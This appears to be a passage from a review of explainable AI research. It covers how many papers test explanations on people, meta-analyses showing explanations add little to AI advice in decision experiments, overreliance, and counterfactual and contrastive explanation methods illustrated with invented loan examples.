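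A more recent count, in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), covers 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024 (the detailed results also list ICLR 2025). Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, 11% formally defined what they meant by interpretability or explainability, and 11% ran a user study. Just over half (56%) claimed to test faithfulness. About 20% emphasised theory, but typically on side issues. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has been developing methods before deciding what they should achieve.

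Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, coded the papers for this review by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand, little more than one per question on average, and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

Errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 12% of papers without one, the figure would be 12% even if no paper had one. The real error on that question is probably smaller, because it is easier to tell whether a paper reports a user study than, say, whether it is mainly about theory. The questions also covered only what papers claim, so the 56% includes every paper that says it tested faithfulness, regardless of the quality of the test.

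Suh and colleagues did the largest count and found human studies in only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers from the past decade that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase that suggested evaluation with people. The team read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128.

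| Review | Papers | How the reviewers classified them | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a workshop reading list | Reading | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 from twelve conferences | Reading | 22% |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 on counterfactual explanations | Reading | 31% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences | Language model | 11% |
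| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from all venues | Keyword search, then reading 253 | 0.7% |

### Why the shares differ so much

Much of the gap comes from the keyword search. A paper passed the second step only if its title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "participants" or "user study", a common name for such a test. A paper therefore counted as untested if the abstract described its test only as "a user study with 200 participants", or if the experiment appeared only in the main text. Suh and colleagues treated about 18,000 papers as untested in this way, without reading them. Of the on-topic papers they did read, 54% had a human study.

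They reply that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would still be only 7%. The arithmetic is right, but 128 is clearly too low a count of the field's human studies. The shares that Nauta and Moshkovitz report already add up to more than 130 papers, from a few conferences and different years. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) did include "user study" and "participant" in its search, and found 97 papers with human tests at nine venues in five years. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Peters and colleagues that found 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022. Some of these papers may not have been among the 18,254, but the 0.7% is best treated as a minimum.

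The choice of venues matters too. Suh and colleagues searched all fields and could pick up any paper with "XAI" in its abstract, including those that only apply an existing tool to new data. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method at a major conference, where one would expect more evaluation.

Differences between conferences may also explain why Moshkovitz and colleagues found half as many user studies as Nauta and colleagues. When Moshkovitz's group applied the same procedure to smaller samples from 2025, they found rates of about 19% for CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% for ACL, a conference on language processing. Both were among the twelve conferences that Nauta's group reviewed.

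Neither review covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) searched databases that cover that field and information science, and collected 100 articles with user studies of explainability.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a human study. Suh and colleagues did not count comparisons of explanations with labels that people had produced earlier. Keane's 31% drops to 25% or less if only studies that test the paper's own method count. Even the studies that count can be poor. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many did little more than ask people whether they found the output explainable.

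The share seems to be between a tenth and a fifth for papers at the leading AI conferences. Nobody has a good figure for the rest of the literature.

### How much social science the field cites

There is less evidence on the field's use of social science than on its testing with people. Suh and colleagues postponed scoring papers for their use of social science, partly because they found the 2017 criteria unclear. Rong and colleagues analysed the references in the 97 papers they reviewed and found very few to work on cognition or psychology compared with work on algorithms. Even researchers who test on people seem mostly not to draw on social science, as was the case in the 2017 scan.

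Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers on explainable AI and analysed their citations. Miller's survey was among the ten computer science works that computer scientists in the field cited most. It received 0.4% of their citations to computer science, compared with 1.4% for the paper that introduced LIME. The philosophy work they cited most was Peter Lipton's essay on contrastive explanation, with 6.4% of their citations to philosophy. The top ten for philosophy also included Hilton and Slugoski's paper on abnormal conditions, although it is really psychology. Miller discusses both works, so his survey may have led many computer scientists to them.

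A paper can cite research without using it. Keane and colleagues think Miller's survey may have convinced the field that counterfactual explanations matter, but they found that designers usually defended their choices by intuition, sometimes with a vague reference to psychology. For example, designers generally agreed that a good counterfactual changes few features, but hardly any had evidence for how few it should change. In the first direct tests, people preferred two or three changes to one.

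Papers that cite the "inmates" paper don't seem more likely to include tests on people either. Among the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited it, and 6 of those had a human study, about the same proportion as in the rest.

### Does every paper need a user study?

These counts show that researchers produce new methods much faster than they test them on people. They don't show whether the methods work, because a method may be excellent without having been tested, or may have been tested and failed. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reports a review of 229 papers with experiments on people, but draws no general conclusion from them about whether explainable AI works.

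The counts also can't show that methods would improve if their designers read more psychology. The reviews only record what papers cite and whether they report a study with people. Testing for improvement would require comparing methods built on social science with methods built without it.

A low share of user studies is not necessarily a failing. Miller and colleagues say they do not want every paper to include experiments on people, and they accept substitute tests without participants, especially for early-stage methods.

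Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments for such tests. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. User studies may also favour simple explanations that match what participants expect over ones that reflect what the network really does. For example, a panel of applicants would probably have approved of the bad advice to repay 2,500 euros, because it was clear.

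Suh and colleagues compare explanation methods to drugs, which no company would sell without clinical trials, however promising the laboratory results. They make an exception for work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, since experts can check the discoveries directly. The comparison is a good argument for testing explanations before a lender sends them to applicants, but a weaker one for requiring such tests in papers, because many drug papers report only laboratory work. Researchers can reasonably publish an untested method as long as they don't claim that people will understand its explanations. Suh and colleagues' strongest evidence is therefore the 109 papers whose abstracts suggested evaluation with people but which reported none.

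Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept automated measures once experiments have validated them, but they want the experiments to show that a measure predicts how well people perform a particular task. Most papers could do without participants once researchers had run those experiments for each task.

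## Controlled experiments: whether explanations improve people's decisions

In most experiments that test explanations on people, participants receive a program's advice, with or without an explanation, and decide whether to follow it, as a loan officer would. On average, adding an explanation has improved these decisions only slightly over advice alone.

### Comparing three groups

A complete experiment has three groups: one decides alone, one gets AI advice, and one gets the same advice with an explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues used this design in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), where participants chose between two answers in tasks based on real-world data. The advice tended to improve their decisions, but adding an explanation brought no specific further improvement.

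An invented example shows why the second group is needed. Suppose three groups of loan officers look at the same 100 old loans and judge whether each borrower repaid. The lender knows the answers, and its program is right about 80 of the loans. The table gives the results for an average officer in each group.

| | Alone | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions on the 80 loans where the program is right | 54 | 68 | 72 |
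| Right decisions on the 20 loans where the program is wrong | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 76% | 76% |
| Overreliance (wrong advice accepted) | n/a | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Underreliance (right advice rejected) | n/a | 12 of 80 (15%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 decisions that are right. For plain advice, it is (68 + 8) / 100. Overreliance is calculated only from the loans the program gets wrong, and underreliance only from those it gets right.

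Explained advice (last column) raised accuracy by 11 points, but plain advice (middle column) did just as well. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss this. Officers who saw explanations accepted more correct advice and more incorrect advice, so their four extra right decisions and four extra mistakes cancelled out. The program alone would have scored 80%, better than any of the groups.

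Whether the two changes cancel out depends on how accurate the program is. If it judged 90 of the loans correctly and officers accepted advice at the same rates as before, they would score 80.5% with plain advice and 83% with explanations. If it was right only half the time, they would score 62.5% with plain advice and 55% with explanations. An experiment could therefore find that explanations help or harm decisions depending on the program's accuracy, even if their effect on officers' behaviour is the same.

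Measures of overreliance can also exaggerate the influence of the advice. Officers who decided alone got 9 of the 20 difficult loans wrong, so the officers with plain advice would probably have made about 9 of their 12 mistakes anyway. Many experimenters therefore ask people for a first decision, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this procedure.

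Asking people to decide before they see the program's advice allows two more precise measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch when they get right advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when they get wrong advice. Neither measure counts cases in which the person and the program agree from the start. The drawback is that deciding first may make people think harder than they would with a tool that shows its advice immediately, and some researchers use the procedure for that purpose.

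### Haag's meta-analysis

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, explanations were shown during the task, and different participants received different kinds of support. Haag excluded experiments in which participants predicted the model's output, because predicting it well is not the same as deciding well.

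Haag combined results from such different tasks using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against plain advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

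If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person without support about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. An effect of 0.09 means that a person with explained advice would outscore a person with plain advice about 52.5% of the time. The two rows come from partly different studies, so the effects can't simply be subtracted, but Haag concludes that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice and little from explaining it.

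An earlier study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered only nine articles. It found that explainable AI improved performance overall, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no statistically significant effect. Haag reports that the estimated effect was about as small as his own and probably missed significance because there were so few studies.

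A single experiment is even less likely to detect an effect of this size. By the standard sample-size formula, a researcher would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of a significant result. Most experiments are far smaller, so it is unsurprising that some show a benefit, some show harm and many show no significant effect.

Haag describes the effect of explanations as highly dependent on circumstances, but it looks somewhat more uniform in his figures. Chance could not explain about half of the variation between the 68 comparisons of advice with and without explanations. When he removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15%, while the average effect barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. This looks more like a small effect in most experiments, with a few exceptions, than like large benefits and harms that average out.

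Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist from medical research. Researchers often did not say how they had assigned people to groups, or they excluded participants after assigning them. The gain over plain advice was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk, and these differences were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it was no longer clearly above zero.

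Only four studies were at high risk, but Haag leniently rated a study as low-risk if its only fault was having no plan published beforehand. The comparison with no support didn't show the same pattern. Its low-risk studies had the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be chance. So the finding that AI advice helps doesn't seem to depend on weak studies, but the finding that explanations help might.

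### Does the kind of explanation matter?

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation with plain advice. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.19), similar past cases 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactual explanations −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21).

Only the interval for attributions lies above zero, but a test of the differences between the three kinds of explanation found nothing significant (p = 0.49). The intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are so wide that either kind could be better than attributions or somewhat harmful. The data therefore don't show that attributions work better than the other two, or that all three work equally well.

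Haag suggests that whether an explanation helps depends on how well it fits the task. This is plausible for counterfactuals, which suit loan applicants who plan to reapply. But a loan officer wants to know whether this borrower will repay, and hearing about a slightly different borrower may not help much.

The studies behind the averages also suggest that the task matters. In two experiments on identifying edible mushrooms, Leichtmann and colleagues found that people did better with explanations than with plain advice. Carton and colleagues asked people to spot abusive online comments and highlighted the passages or words that a program had classified as abusive. Participants with the program's help did slightly worse than those without it, and the highlights led them to miss more abuse. Carton and colleagues suspected that people were thinking less about the comments. Highlighting may be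 more useful for mushrooms, where a layperson could overlook an important feature, than for comments, which most people can already read.

### Seeing how a model works

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis used post-hoc explanations, so it provides little evidence about interpretable models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether people do better with a model they can follow for themselves.

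Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model like our short formula. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight inputs, shown either with its weights or as a black box. Everyone with a model got the same prediction for each apartment, so any differences between those four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

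After practising on ten apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so in Lipton's terms they could simulate it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, although following it would have helped because it was more accurate than they were. On the unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

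The later experiments were designed to find out why. The second used lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, and gave similar results. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

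Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people were overloaded with information. Someone studying the weights may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight weights did worst on several measures.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that simplified experiments could test an explanation by asking whether people can predict the model's output. The participants here passed that test and still failed to catch the model's mistakes, so passing it doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors. The result also undermines the idea that a visible formula will by itself make users more alert. It doesn't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, which also rests on letting experts check a model before anyone uses it.

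### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in earlier experiments that had found benefits from explanations. The AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people given the AI's advice with explanations 75%. People did better with the explained advice, but relying on the AI alone would have been more accurate.

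Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and AI correct each other's mistakes, so that together they do better than either alone. They therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

The explanations for the reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The explanations for the logic questions were short written arguments. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence level.

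People and AI together did better than either alone in every condition with AI advice. But explanations did not significantly increase accuracy compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in our invented table.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how this happens. If the program highlights an enthusiastic first sentence, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint at the end. When the researchers also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, people accepted wrong advice less readily, but their overall accuracy was no better. Bansal and colleagues then showed evidence for the other answer only when the AI was unsure. This did not significantly improve accuracy either, though people showed signs of following the AI more selectively.

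Reingold and colleagues, whose experiment is in Haag's collection, later found something similar with fake hotel reviews. Explanations that included evidence against the AI's answer reduced overreliance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The explanations apparently made people more sceptical of the AI's answers in general, rather than only the wrong ones.

### The cost of checking

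Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason for these disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Tasks and explanations both vary in how much mental effort they take. People weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, and accepting the advice is often easier. Explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

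Suppose a program reads an applicant's documents and reports an income of 40,000 euros. If it highlights the payslip line where it found that number, an officer can see in seconds whether it misread 14,000 as 40,000. An attribution of 20 points for income gives the officer nothing to compare with the documents, and checking it would take as long as reading the whole file. Highlighted words in a beer review are little easier to check, because people have to read the review to find out whether the words are representative.

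Vasconcelos and colleagues report evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without extra measures to make people think. The stakes also affect how carefully people check. Raees and Papangelis cite this work's example that someone will check more carefully before sending an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

Raees and Papangelis found, in the experiments they reviewed, that people relied on AI more appropriately when they had to engage with the problem before accepting an answer, or when they were offered a second opinion. They list the usual feature-based explanations and similar past cases as having no effect on appropriate reliance.

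The theory of costs fits most of the experiments above, including the one where a short note about unusual apartments, similar to the payslip clue, helped people when a full display of the weights did not. But an explanation can only make checking easier if there is something to check against. A loan officer can use one to catch a misread payslip but not a bad forecast, because nobody can look up whether a borrower will repay next year.

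### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested four kinds of explanation on loan applications. Their 288 participants each practised on eight applications and then decided on eight more. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its accuracy on past cases. The other four groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation: similar past cases, SHAP attributions, a rule, or three counterfactuals.

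Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 48 people in each, the study could not have detected an effect as small as Haag's, so its result is compatible with his. The AI's confidence had a much clearer influence. The odds that people agreed with a recommendation were more than three times as high when the AI's confidence was high. This is a problem if the confidence is misleading. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right on only 63% of the applications they saw.

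Cau and Spano found no significant differences in their main comparison. They write in their abstract that counterfactual explanations "enhanced overall accuracy", but this claim comes from analyses that went beyond their original hypotheses. In those analyses, people shown counterfactuals also followed correct advice more often and found the task easier when the AI was right, although they rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than attributions. These findings are worth testing again, but they don't outweigh the main result.

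In a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), Cau and Spano reanalysed data from 146 participants in the loan study and 96 in a study of job applications. They compared attributions for the individual case with explanations they call "model-centric", such as rules or summaries of the model's general behaviour. When the AI was right, participants' odds of making the right decision were 1.46 times as high with attributions as with model-centric explanations.

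When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of attributions depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure with a short questionnaire. Attributions reduced overreliance among people who enjoy such thinking less and increased overreliance among those who enjoy it more. This pattern is somewhat surprising, but it rests on only 133 decisions and barely reached significance (p = 0.041), and the loan study found no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

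The comparison is also less clear-cut than its labels suggest, because the "model-centric" explanation in the loan study was a rule produced for the particular application. Both groups had explanations, so neither result can show whether explaining the advice was better than leaving it unexplained.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person judged twelve cars and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. A group of 102 participants also saw SHAP attributions. The original model was right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right for only half of the cars.

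On average, people followed the AI's advice from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI made their answers slightly worse. Explanations made little difference to either number. The correlation between having an explanation and being misled was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group this size.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations can cause overreliance. People who received explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes followed wrong advice more often. But after accounting for trust and responsibility, the researchers found that people who rated the AI as more transparent followed wrong advice less often.

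This account of how an explanation might both help and harm is reasonable, but the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's attitudes. Someone who tends to believe computers might rate the AI highly on every question and also follow its advice, even if the explanation caused neither. The experiment provides good evidence that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but much weaker evidence that they led people into mistakes.

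### Why trust is not good reliance

Many studies measure people's trust in a system instead of their decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 such studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results section. "Weak" seems right, since explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed considerably from study to study.

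Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations improve decisions. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what people do with its advice. Reliance is good only if people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The officers in our table who saw explanations might well say they trusted the program more, and they did follow it more often, but they were no more accurate. Conversely, as Raees and Papangelis point out, someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

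In experiments that Haag included, explanations did not always increase both trust and accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested several attribution methods on credit ratings and on predictions of reoffending. The explanations increased trust and made the AI seem fairer, but whether they improved accuracy depended on the method. In Wang and Ding's experiment on predicting product sales, explanations led people to follow the AI more often and decide more accurately, but people did not report more trust.

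Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself, rather than on trust. If a system is unreliable, a study that reports only an increase in trust might be describing a harmful effect.

### Who took part, and in what

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers, and in nearly half the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. In Cau and Spano's loan study, participants rated their experience with loan approval at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

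The experiments were also short and had low stakes. The loan study paid participants £2.70, plus 12 pence for each correct decision, and took 18 minutes on average. The study with twelve cars took about 14 minutes, and participants got no feedback on how they were doing. A real loan officer might use the same program for years and see which borrowers default. That experience could teach the officer when to doubt the program or lead them to stop reading the explanations, and we can't learn which from experiments this short.

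The little evidence available does not suggest that experts benefit more from explanations than other people do, even though they know what a sensible reason looks like. Gombolay and colleagues, also in Haag's collection, tested explanations on neurological diagnoses, first with the general public and then with medical participants. The explanations did not consistently improve accuracy, and if anything, more experienced participants seemed to do worse.

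Haag's meta-analysis measures only accuracy. Explanations might also save time or teach people something, but Haag left out studies that showed people an explanation after one decision to help with the next. Explanations can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. Goyal and colleagues had people decide on loans with the help of a biased model. Explanations generally improved people's decisions but also brought those decisions closer to the model's biases.

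Most of these experiments used standard explanations, and few used designs taken from psychology. They also tested only people who receive advice and make the decision. Loan officers' average accuracy, for example, would not show any benefit to developers or loan applicants.

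## Explanation methods built from social science, and experiments that tested them

Some researchers have used findings from psychology to design explanations, then tested the explanations on people. One design describes what would have changed the outcome, and another compares the program's choice with the one a person would probably make. Other designs replace the recommendation with evidence about every option, or make people think before they see the advice.

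### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

With the short formula, the lender can work out by hand how much debt our applicant would need to repay. With a black box, a program has to search for the answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the most similar applicant who would get the desired result. If x is our applicant's data, f the model and y′ the desired output, the program looks for the data x′ that

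minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d is the distance between the two applicants. A search like this can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so they run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result.

The distance has to combine euros with years. As a sensible first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread, and adding up the results:

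d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. If five past applicants had incomes of 30, 38, 45, 55 and 70, the median is 45. Their distances from it are 15, 7, 0, 10 and 25, and the median of those distances is 10. Suppose that the spreads for debts and years in the job are 5 and 2. Our applicant needs 2 more points:

| Change | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 more income | 10 | 0.4 |
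| 2.5 less debt | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 more year in the job | 2 | 0.5 |

The program therefore tells the applicant that an income of 44,000 euros would have been enough. If past applicants' debts had varied more, with a spread of 8, the distance for debts would be about 0.31 and the program would name debts instead, even though the applicant and the formula were the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this as a key challenge for the method, because the scales of different inputs rarely correspond meaningfully.

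The choice of distance also affects how many changes the explanation mentions. Getting one point from income and one from debts would have a distance of 0.45, so changing income alone is nearer. If the program squared the changes before adding them, the nearest counterfactual would be to earn about 1,750 euros more, repay about 700 euros and stay in the job for a little over three more months. An explanation with three changes is harder to remember and perhaps harder to act on.

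A lender may also want to leave out changes that the applicant cannot make. Applicants cannot make time pass faster, and many cannot get a raise by asking. If the lender considers only changes this applicant can make, its explanation may name debts even though a smaller change in income would be enough. Which restriction is right cannot be decided mathematically, and an applicant who could easily get a raise might prefer the original explanation, which named income.

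### Counterfactual against causal explanations

The psychological case for counterfactuals rests on the finding that people make sense of events by imagining how they could have gone differently. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, give a more specific reason to expect counterfactuals to help, which is that they lead people to think of both the facts and an alternative. People who hear that a driver would have been over the alcohol limit if she had not eaten think of both possibilities, whereas people who hear that she was under the limit because she had eaten at first think only of the facts. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both possibilities, while people who heard a causal statement looked only at the picture of the facts.

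According to this theory, a counterfactual carries more information than a causal explanation but takes more effort to understand, so it won't necessarily work better. People also seem to produce counterfactuals less often. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a study in which people thinking about an imagined misfortune came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones.

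Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal explanations with 127 people. Participants guessed whether a simulated app would classify drinkers as over the legal limit for driving, given their weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. After each of 40 practice cases, they saw the app's decision. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

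Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Ratings differed much more. The counterfactual group averaged 27.8 on a satisfaction scale, the control group 25.9 and the causal group 22.8, and trust ratings followed the same order. People clearly liked counterfactuals better than causal explanations, but there was no clear sign that counterfactuals helped them understand the app better than causal explanations did.

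Warren and colleagues see an ethical problem in explanations that make people feel better about a system without teaching them anything about it. They describe an earlier study of an app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the app better than people without explanations, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

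The comparison also gave counterfactuals an advantage. Someone who reads that 3 units would have been fine learns something about where the limit lies, while "because he drank 4 units" only repeats a fact already on the screen. Warren and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low ratings of causal explanations. A causal explanation that mentioned the limit might have done better.

Whichever explanation they read, participants did better with yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the drinker had a full stomach, than with quantities such as weight. Only their judgements about the yes-or-no inputs improved with practice. The number of possible values may explain this, since drinking time took 60 values and sex only two. Methods for generating counterfactuals generally ignore the difference between yes-or-no inputs and quantities. A lender that could truthfully mention either a missed payment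 or a debt of 7,500 euros might do better to mention the missed payment.

Celar and Byrne removed most of the difference in content between counterfactual and causal explanations. Their counterfactuals were only that a driver would have been over the limit if she had had more drinks, and their causal explanations were that she was under it because she had had few. In their first experiment, 177 people rated such explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's result for 16 others. Participants again rated counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation.

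In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive. This time the ratings did not differ significantly, but decisions were slightly more accurate after counterfactuals (p = 0.03). Celar and Byrne had expected counterfactuals to be more useful for people's own decisions, because people use them in daily life to plan what to do next time.

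The advantage depended on the outcome, however. People did better after counterfactuals when the right answer was that driving was safe, and better after causal explanations when it was unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the actual outcome was good ("you would have been over the limit"), and a causal explanation mentions it when the actual outcome was bad. If they are right, counterfactuals would have less force in their usual application, lending, because lenders mostly need to explain refusals.

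Half of the participants in each experiment instead judged the safety of chemicals, an unfamiliar subject, from the same numbers under technical labels. Their accuracy was only 56 to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two further experiments reversed all the app's verdicts, so that every decision and explanation was wrong. People now rated the explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice that something was wrong. Celar and Byrne list finance as a subject on which people may have few beliefs of their own, so loan applicants may also have trouble noticing a bad explanation.

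### A formal account of contrast

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) turned Peter Lipton's rule about citing the difference between fact and foil into a definition precise enough for a program. The definition uses a structural causal model, which lists variables and gives an equation for each that determines its value from the others. In such a model, a set of values causes an outcome if changing them would have prevented the outcome and no smaller set would have been enough.

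A contrastive cause is then a pair of settings for the same variables. For a question about a fact and a foil, it must meet these conditions:

- The first setting is what actually happened, and is at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not happen.
- The second setting would be at least part of a cause of the foil in some situation that the model allows.
- The two settings have no values in common.
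- No larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

Miller's example is a program that classifies insects and spiders by their features. In the program's model, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. If someone asks why the program called a picture a bee rather than a fly, the answer cites only the stinger and the wings. The legs and eyes also contributed to the classification, but they are the same for a fly. Miller proves that changing all the variables in such an answer to their contrasting values (here, no stinger and two wings) makes the program output the foil, which is the alternative named in the question (here, a fly).

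The account treats questions about two real cases separately, because the program can answer them by comparing two sets of facts, without constructing a hypothetical case. The program can also compare two versions of a model. Suppose that last year our lender subtracted only 0.5 points for each thousand euros of debt. With the same income, job and debts as now, our applicant would have scored 20 + 6 − 5 = 21 and got the loan. The right answer to "why did you approve me last year but not this year?" is that the lender changed its formula. A feature attribution for this year's score would not show that change. Miller knew of no work in AI that addressed such questions, although doctors in one study had asked to see past patients with similar symptoms and different diagnoses.

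Miller also objects that most methods for answering "why not?" questions produce counterfactual explanations rather than contrastive ones. The difference is hard to see when there are only two outcomes. Someone who asks why a lender refused a loan instead of approving it wants to know what would have had to be different, and a counterfactual gives roughly that.

It becomes clearer with more options. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, describe a program that recommends exercise. Natalie is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She likes indoor activities in groups. The program suggests pilates, while most people would choose resistance training. With invented points, its reasoning might look like this:

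| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Fits her preferences | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | +2 |

An ordinary explanation lists all four advantages of pilates. A contrastive explanation uses only the rows where the two exercises differ. Resistance training builds more muscle, but pilates does much more for flexibility. A counterfactual explanation describes how a change in Natalie's preferences would have changed the recommendation. If she had not cared about flexibility, pilates would have had 5 points and the program would have recommended resistance training.

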